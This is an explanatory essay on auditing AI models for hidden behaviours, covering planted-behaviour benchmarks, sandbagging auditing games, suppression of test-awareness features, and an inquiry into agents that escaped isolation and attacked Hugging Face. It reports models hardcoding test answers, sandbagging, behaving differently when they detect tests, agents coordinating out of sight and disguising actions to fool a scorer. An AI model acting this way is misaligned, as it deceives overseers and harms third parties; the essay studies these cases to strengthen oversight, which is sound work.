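Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigating agent. In one test, they gave a tool's output directly to a language model and asked it to name the planted behaviour. In another, a second model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output pointed towards it. Several tools that did well in these tests did not make the agent more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

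One reason was that the agent underused its tools. It never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools also misled the agent. A steering direction meant to make models more honest often made them claim misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. It succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with this tool, far fewer than with no tool.

The agent could also have the right evidence without seeing what it meant. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found closely related features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that a feature fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out an unknown behaviour from a list of features. Papers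 that show readers a planted behaviour and then the matching feature therefore make the tool look more useful than it would be to an auditor.

The low scores for internal tools are partly due to the agent, a fairly small model. A better investigator might have learned more from the same output. The scoring was also generous, because an agent that always included "flatters users" among its ten guesses would be right about some models without any evidence. This applies to every tool, so it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between tools.

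Later work on the same models had similar results. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model with its version from before the behaviour was planted. It reports that a method based on the difference in weights did much better than earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on conversation-trained ones. A method that used only the two models' output probabilities matched the weight-based method.

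### A game the auditors lost

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding a capability during an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that the auditors classified only 1 of 5 models correctly in the first phase. They flagged all three models that were not sandbagging and missed one that was. In the second phase, when they could also fine-tune the models, they classified 2 of 5 correctly.

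Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the game can't show that the methods were worse than guessing. It does show that they could fail badly against people trying to defeat them. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also flagged models that weren't sandbagging and only had odd styles of speech, and the auditors didn't know which warnings to trust. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* still rates internal methods as more promising than methods based on outputs alone, the reverse of the ranking in AuditBench. The best tool evidently depends on what is hidden in the model and how well its ordinary outputs conceal it.

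### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

We can use these scores to predict how well auditors would do with natural misbehaviour only if planted behaviour resembles it. There is good reason to think planted behaviour is often easier to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by further training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Julian Minder and colleagues found that this leaves clear traces. The average difference between the new model's activations and the original's can reveal the subject of the extra training, even when both models are processing unrelated text.

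In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that, with a few exceptions, the models showed it about equally often. The success of four internal tools still varied greatly between versions.

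In the most realistic version, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one of the original training stages instead of adding it afterwards. These quirks were often harder to detect with the tools, which generally did worse still on models that had learned a quirk from another model's outputs. Otherwise, no training method was consistently easy or hard across quirks, tools and models, so a tool's score on one quirk does little to predict its score on another.

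Narrow training can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The models had learned in training to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no explanation when asked to explain its decision. The models' average score for general conversation had fallen to about 86% of the original model's.

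Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which restored much of the general ability the models had lost. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general ability recovered most. In 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, it also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). These are correlations, and the 19 models have only three different quirks among them, so something else about the training could explain both the lost ability and the logit lens's failure.

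The two studies point in opposite directions, but both can be right, because a model may carry an unnaturally clear trace of its extra training and also be too damaged for some tools to read. So we can't correct a benchmark score by assuming that natural cases are harder. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future model with a real problem.

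The training material also differs. Anthropic's teams succeeded by finding documents that described the errors. In AuditBench, the most successful tool had models continue plain text, and it worked best on models that had learned from documents. In both cases, the auditors largely recovered what the researchers had written. If a model became deferential because human raters, across millions of comparisons, slightly preferred agreeable answers, there might be no such document to recover.

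Taylor and colleagues add that natural sandbagging could be easier to detect than their version if the model had to reason about when to sandbag, or harder if the model adapted to the auditors' methods.

### Internal evidence about behaviour nobody planted

Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, contain some evidence about natural behaviour. Much of the evidence in Anthropic's cards is about whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives a fuller account of the experiment in which that model no longer got a perfect score after researchers subtracted a direction associated with testing.

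They first compared the finished model with an earlier version from the same training. Several features, including ones for fake or suspicious content and for fictional content, had become more active on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave but had changed little on ordinary documents. More than 80% of the finished model's responses to one set of 100 scenarios also mentioned being tested.

The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them had no effect on its actions. Suppressing most of the others led to misaligned actions in 1% to 5% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8% or 9%. The researchers had tuned the strength of suppression to make the effects visible, so the highest rate is a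 poor guide to how the model would behave if it didn't recognise tests.

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features, and the model took no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that not just any disturbance to the model produces the effect. However, the random features were matched in size only to the other autoencoder features, not to the four directions from contrasting prompts, so the control is less informative about those directions.

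The result also depended on the scenarios. Suppression raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent in a test of whether the model would sabotage research, but the rate stayed at zero in a test on financial crimes. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour and that the model had also improved in other ways.

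Making a model misbehave by suppressing a feature doesn't show how much that feature normally matters. To find out, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version without intervening. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. So mostly other factors usually determine whether this model behaves well in a given scenario. Anthropic also says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism. Recognising a test might lead the model to make a calculated attempt to look good, or might just remind it of its ethical principles.

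Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the same model, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to recognising tests. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results from three scenarios for its next release, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model identified them as tests so often that the results would not represent its behaviour in real situations.

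By 2026, similar experiments had become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's recognition of tests made it somewhat more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more helpful to real criminals than it is in tests, or asking itself whether it is being tested might be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also do this with a real criminal. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same features are active during real attempts at misuse. If they are, the second explanation becomes more likely.

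Other claims in the cards rest on reading a model's internals, which is weaker evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could apparently distinguish most tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. A probe could support the claim about the representations, but not the claim about their effect on behaviour.

That month, Anthropic also wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and that analyses of its internals indicate it is aware of doing wrong at the time. The word "aware" calls for caution because a feature for wrongdoing could be active for different reasons. If it is active while a model deletes a file, the model may represent its own action as wrong, or the feature may be responding to a rule against deletion in the prompt. It would help to check whether the feature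 is also active when the prompt contains the same rule and the model obeys it.

Anthropic also seems to use features to search for problems. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company monitored features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking during training, and flagged transcripts in which those features were unusually active. This resembles a real audit more than the games do, because nobody had planted a problem to find. But a system that flags the most extreme transcripts will flag some even when nothing is wrong, so people or other models still have to check them.

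Anthropic ran nearly all of these experiments on its own models, whose weights are private. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the analysis of the model's internals under the heading "Reliability of this assessment", which fits the main role of internal tools so far quite well. They have mostly helped Anthropic judge how far to trust its behavioural tests, and have rarely replaced those tests.

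### Finding a behaviour and explaining it

AuditBench scores an agent on whether it names a model's behaviour, so an agent that correctly reports "this model defers to users who are wrong" succeeds even if it doesn't identify the cause. Auditors often want to know what a model does, and sending many varied prompts is a sensible way to find out. But the benchmark doesn't test explanations of behaviour, so these scores don't show that black-box tools are also better at explaining it.

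The teams in Anthropic's game did have to find a root cause, and the winning teams traced the model's tendency to what it had learned in training. That explanation doesn't show what happened inside the model when it wrote a particular recipe. The chocolate could have come from the general objective, or from a habit that the training on 47 errors had also produced. Only the omelette experiment, in which researchers switched features on and off during a single answer, addressed this question.

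Researchers could use planted behaviours to test explanations by planting the same behaviour with different causes. Suppose they trained one model on recipes with chocolate until adding it became a habit, and trained another to exploit any errors it had learned about in reward models, including a tendency to overrate recipes with chocolate. Both would put chocolate in an omelette, so an auditor who reported only the behaviour would be right about both. To explain the behaviour, the auditor would have to identify which cause each model had. The researchers could check that the causes really differed by teaching both models about a new reward-model error unrelated to food. Only the second model should start to exploit it.

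## What an external audit could ask for and conclude

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can check an auditor's explanation against what they did, but after a real incident there is no known answer to check against. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and their findings appeared in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

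### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The inquiry therefore relied on written records and included no experiments on that model or measurements of its activations.

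In ExploitGym, each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. These agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the right flaw. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

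This conclusion rests largely on what the agents wrote. METR used AI models to classify the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. The models identified an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When limited to one main motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR cautions that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

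The AI readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the other 5% or so of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

METR checked whether it had the right transcripts. On its first two visits it had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 15 messages about the attack and could find the senders of only three in this set. At METR's request, OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR could then trace 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its data. If METR had accepted the first set, it would have based its explanation of the attack on a minority of the activity.

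Even a complete set of transcripts can be inaccurate. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained actions that agents had disguised while testing ways to fool the scorer. The cases METR found were small and obvious, and it found no sign that agents had falsified their chains of thought. But an auditor can't assume that a log shows what an agent did if the agent could tamper with it.

### What reruns and activations could add

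The figure of 97 out of 100 has no comparison group. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already active on the message board joined the attack, so at most 53 didn't. If nearly all of the agents that didn't join were just as interested in the scorer, this interest can't explain why some agents joined and others didn't. It could still explain why the attack happened at all, because agents with no interest in the scorer might never have started it.

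Reruns could test that. OpenAI could restore the model and restart 100 agents from just before they joined, with a note saying that the scorer looks only at the final answer, and another 100 with an irrelevant note of the same length. If 90 joined with the irrelevant note and 30 with the informative one, the agents' belief about the scorer was a major cause. One agent's justification for carrying on was "task impossible, peers doing it", which suggests two further causes to vary. Researchers could give agents a solvable task, or replay the message board without the messages about the attack. These tests require a working model and a copy of everything the agents received from outside, but not activations.

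An auditor could ask for activations to check claims about what an agent represented but did not write. In its search, METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people. The agents might have given little weight to being caught by people, or they might have considered it without writing about it. Researchers could use a probe to look for signs that the agents had considered it, but they would have to change the relevant activations to learn whether this affected the agents' decisions.

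A third group of questions concerns training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they joined in so readily. To test this, an auditor would need training records and, ideally, a similar model without that training. OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave the origins of the behaviour out of the inquiry.

### What each level of access can support

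An auditor's access limits which causal claims they can make.

| Access | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, with freely chosen prompts | Changing this part of the prompt changes how often the model gives this answer | How the change had its effect, and causes nobody thought to vary |
| Chain of thought as well | The model wrote this reason before acting. If the auditor can edit the text and continue the run, this passage affects the answer | Causes that the model didn't write down |
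| Internal tests run by the developer | Changing this activation changes the answer, if the developer has reported the tests fully and correctly | Whether the developer chose favourable tests or left some out |
| Direct access to weights | Changing this activation changes the answer, in tests that the auditor chose and ran | Which concept the activation carries, and whether other routes matter |

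An auditor can have a deeper level of access without the more basic ones. METR could read raw chains of thought, which most outsiders never see, but it couldn't send any prompts to the main model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, treats the ability to send prompts and see outputs as the minimum for an informative audit. By that standard, METR had too little access to the main model, although it had an unusually rich record of what the model had done.

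*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors can easily query an AI system many times, and that this carries less risk than stronger forms of access. It also says the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This claim is too strong for a model that can recognise an audit and change its behaviour. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access and how they should standardise their methods.

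### The case for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who see only outputs will miss too much. They can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they must guess which ones matter. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, they may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. And a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

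Auditors who have the weights can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently, because they can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a bad output. They can alter activations directly to look for failures that are hard to trigger with text. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability returns, as it sometimes does after a few examples.

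Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of fair answers. Auditors will rarely get this result, because the user's words are in the prompt and the classifier will usually succeed. The auditor will then have to intervene to find out whether the model uses the information.

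Casper and colleagues wrote before the experiments in which simple prompting tools found planted behaviours more often than internal tools did. Those experiments weaken any claim that internal tools are generally better at finding problems. They weaken the case for access to the weights less, because an auditor with the weights can still use every prompting tool and is no worse off unless internal tools give misleading leads that waste the auditor's time.

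Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Auditors could use it to trace a behaviour to its source in training, as the winning teams did in Anthropic's auditing game.

### Security and secrecy

Developers have two serious objections. Someone could steal a model's weights through the auditor and misuse them, and an audit could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards in response.

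The technical option is to let auditors run their tests on the developer's servers without copying the weights. In one version, auditors get full access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and submit the code for the developer to run on the real one. Such access is hard to secure because even results that look harmless, such as the products of weights and activations, could allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which developers can object to a particular request and have somebody else decide. They say that how to design a system that is both secure and flexible enough for auditors is an open research problem.

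Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, just as nuclear inspectors visit nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The legal safeguards are modeled mainly on financial auditing, where contracts restrict what auditors may disclose and laws limit their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues note that AI companies already risk leaks through their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

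METR's inquiry used the physical option and partly separated what investigators could see from what they could publish. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR could state at the top of the report whether anything important was missing. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the text notes otherwise.

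This protects secrets better than it protects the auditor's independence. METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Still, an auditor who needs an invitation has a reason to be lenient, unlike an inspector with a legal right of entry.

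### What an evidence file should contain

An auditor who can't do every test personally could ask the developer for a file that makes its causal claim checkable. It would contain:

1. The exact claim, including the answers and inputs it covers.
2. A definition of each variable and how the developer measured it.
3. The interventions, fixed before anyone saw the results.
4. Null controls for each intervention.
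5. The size of each effect, with its uncertainty.
6. Results on inputs that played no part in finding the cause.
7. Rival explanations, with tests that could tell them apart.
8. Everything a second team needs to run the tests again.

The file should also disclose its assumptions in the way that Lin and Liu recommend for research papers.

Suppose a model in a simulated company refuses to move money to an unfamiliar account, and the developer says the model refused because it detected a test. If this is right, the refusal is poor evidence of how the model would treat real customers.

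The claim could mean that artificial-looking details in the prompt caused the refusal, which the auditor can check by changing the prompt. It could also mean that the model represented the situation as a test and that this representation caused the refusal, which requires an internal intervention to check. The file has to cover both, because artificial details could cause a refusal without involving that representation.

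The developer then defines a refusal as a run in which the money doesn't move, and has people judge unclear cases without knowing which condition they came from. It turns off any separate filter. To measure detection, it fits a direction in the activations that distinguishes known tests from real use, using no examples from the disputed scenario. It uses other prompts to choose the layers and the strength of the edit, and records these choices before the main experiment.

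With 200 runs in each condition, the results might look like this:

| Condition | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 184 | 92% |
| Artificial details replaced with realistic ones | 118 | 59% |
| Test direction removed from the activations | 124 | 62% |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels removed | 176 | 88% |
| Random direction of matching size removed | 180 | 90% |

Removing the test direction lowers the refusal rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22 to 38. That drop is 26 points larger than the scrambled-label control's, give or take about 8. The edit to the prompt has a similar effect, so there is decent evidence that detecting a test made refusal more likely.

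But the developer's sentence is still too strong, because the model refuses in 62% of runs even without the test direction. If removing the direction never causes a refusal, about a third of the refusals (30 of every 92) depended on it. An accurate conclusion would be that detecting a test raised the chance of refusal from about 62% to 92%. In the particular case that started the argument, the model would probably have refused even if it hadn't detected a test.

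These intervals assume that the developer fixed the number of runs in advance. If it might stop early, it needs the wider intervals of a confidence sequence. In the simplest version that Asiaee describes, the margin after n observations is

√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

At 95% confidence, 200 runs give a margin of about 19 points for a single refusal rate if the number of runs was not fixed in advance, compared with 9.6 points if it was. The file should therefore include the stopping rule as well as the number of runs.

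Several rival explanations fit the table. Each makes a prediction that the auditor can check:

| Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The artificial details made the model suspect fraud, not a test | Give it a realistic task with signs of fraud, and see whether the "test" direction becomes active |
| Removing the direction weakens refusals in general | Remove it on plainly harmful requests with no signs of a test |
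| The model noticed the test, but refused only because the request was harmful | Removing the direction should make no difference |

The last explanation is wrong as a general account but may be correct for most of the individual refusals. The first is the most troublesome, because a model that refuses suspicious transfers will also protect real customers. If the direction responds as strongly to fraud as to tests, the file supports only the claim that something associated with artificial or suspicious content raised the refusal rate.

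Next, the auditor writes 30 new scenarios that the developer hasn't seen. Suppose removing the direction lowers the refusal rate by 30 percentage points in the ten scenarios about money but doesn't change it in the other 20. The developer should then restrict the claim to requests about money. Running each scenario 50 times would give 1,500 runs, but the sample for judging whether the finding generalises would still be 30 scenarios.

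Finally, a second team repeats the main tests using the saved prompts, code and directions. It could work at the developer's offices or send in code, so it wouldn't need its own copy of the weights. It should also fit a new direction from different examples, because an exact repetition would reproduce any mistake in the original. All this requires the developer to keep the model in working order. OpenAI's decision to lock away its research model made such work impossible for METR.

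### Current rules and promises

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal right to inspect a model's internals. When the European Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The wording seems broad enough to cover activations, though it doesn't name them. The power belongs to the Commission, so a customer who wants to know why a model refused a request can't use it.

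Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Under its measure on monitoring models after release, signatories should give independent evaluators access to a model's most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. With this access, an evaluator could read the chains of thought, as METR could, and also run the prompt experiments that METR couldn't. The measure doesn't list access to activations.

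California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would not give auditors the right to examine a model's internals.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls without experimenting on a model, so a promise to appoint one does not guarantee access to weights or activations.

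Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see problems early and ask for records before they disappear. But METR's researchers couldn't run the model they were investigating, even though they were inside OpenAI's offices. To test a claim like the one about the refusal, embedded evaluators would need terms that let them choose the interventions, run them on a preserved model and publish results the company dislikes.
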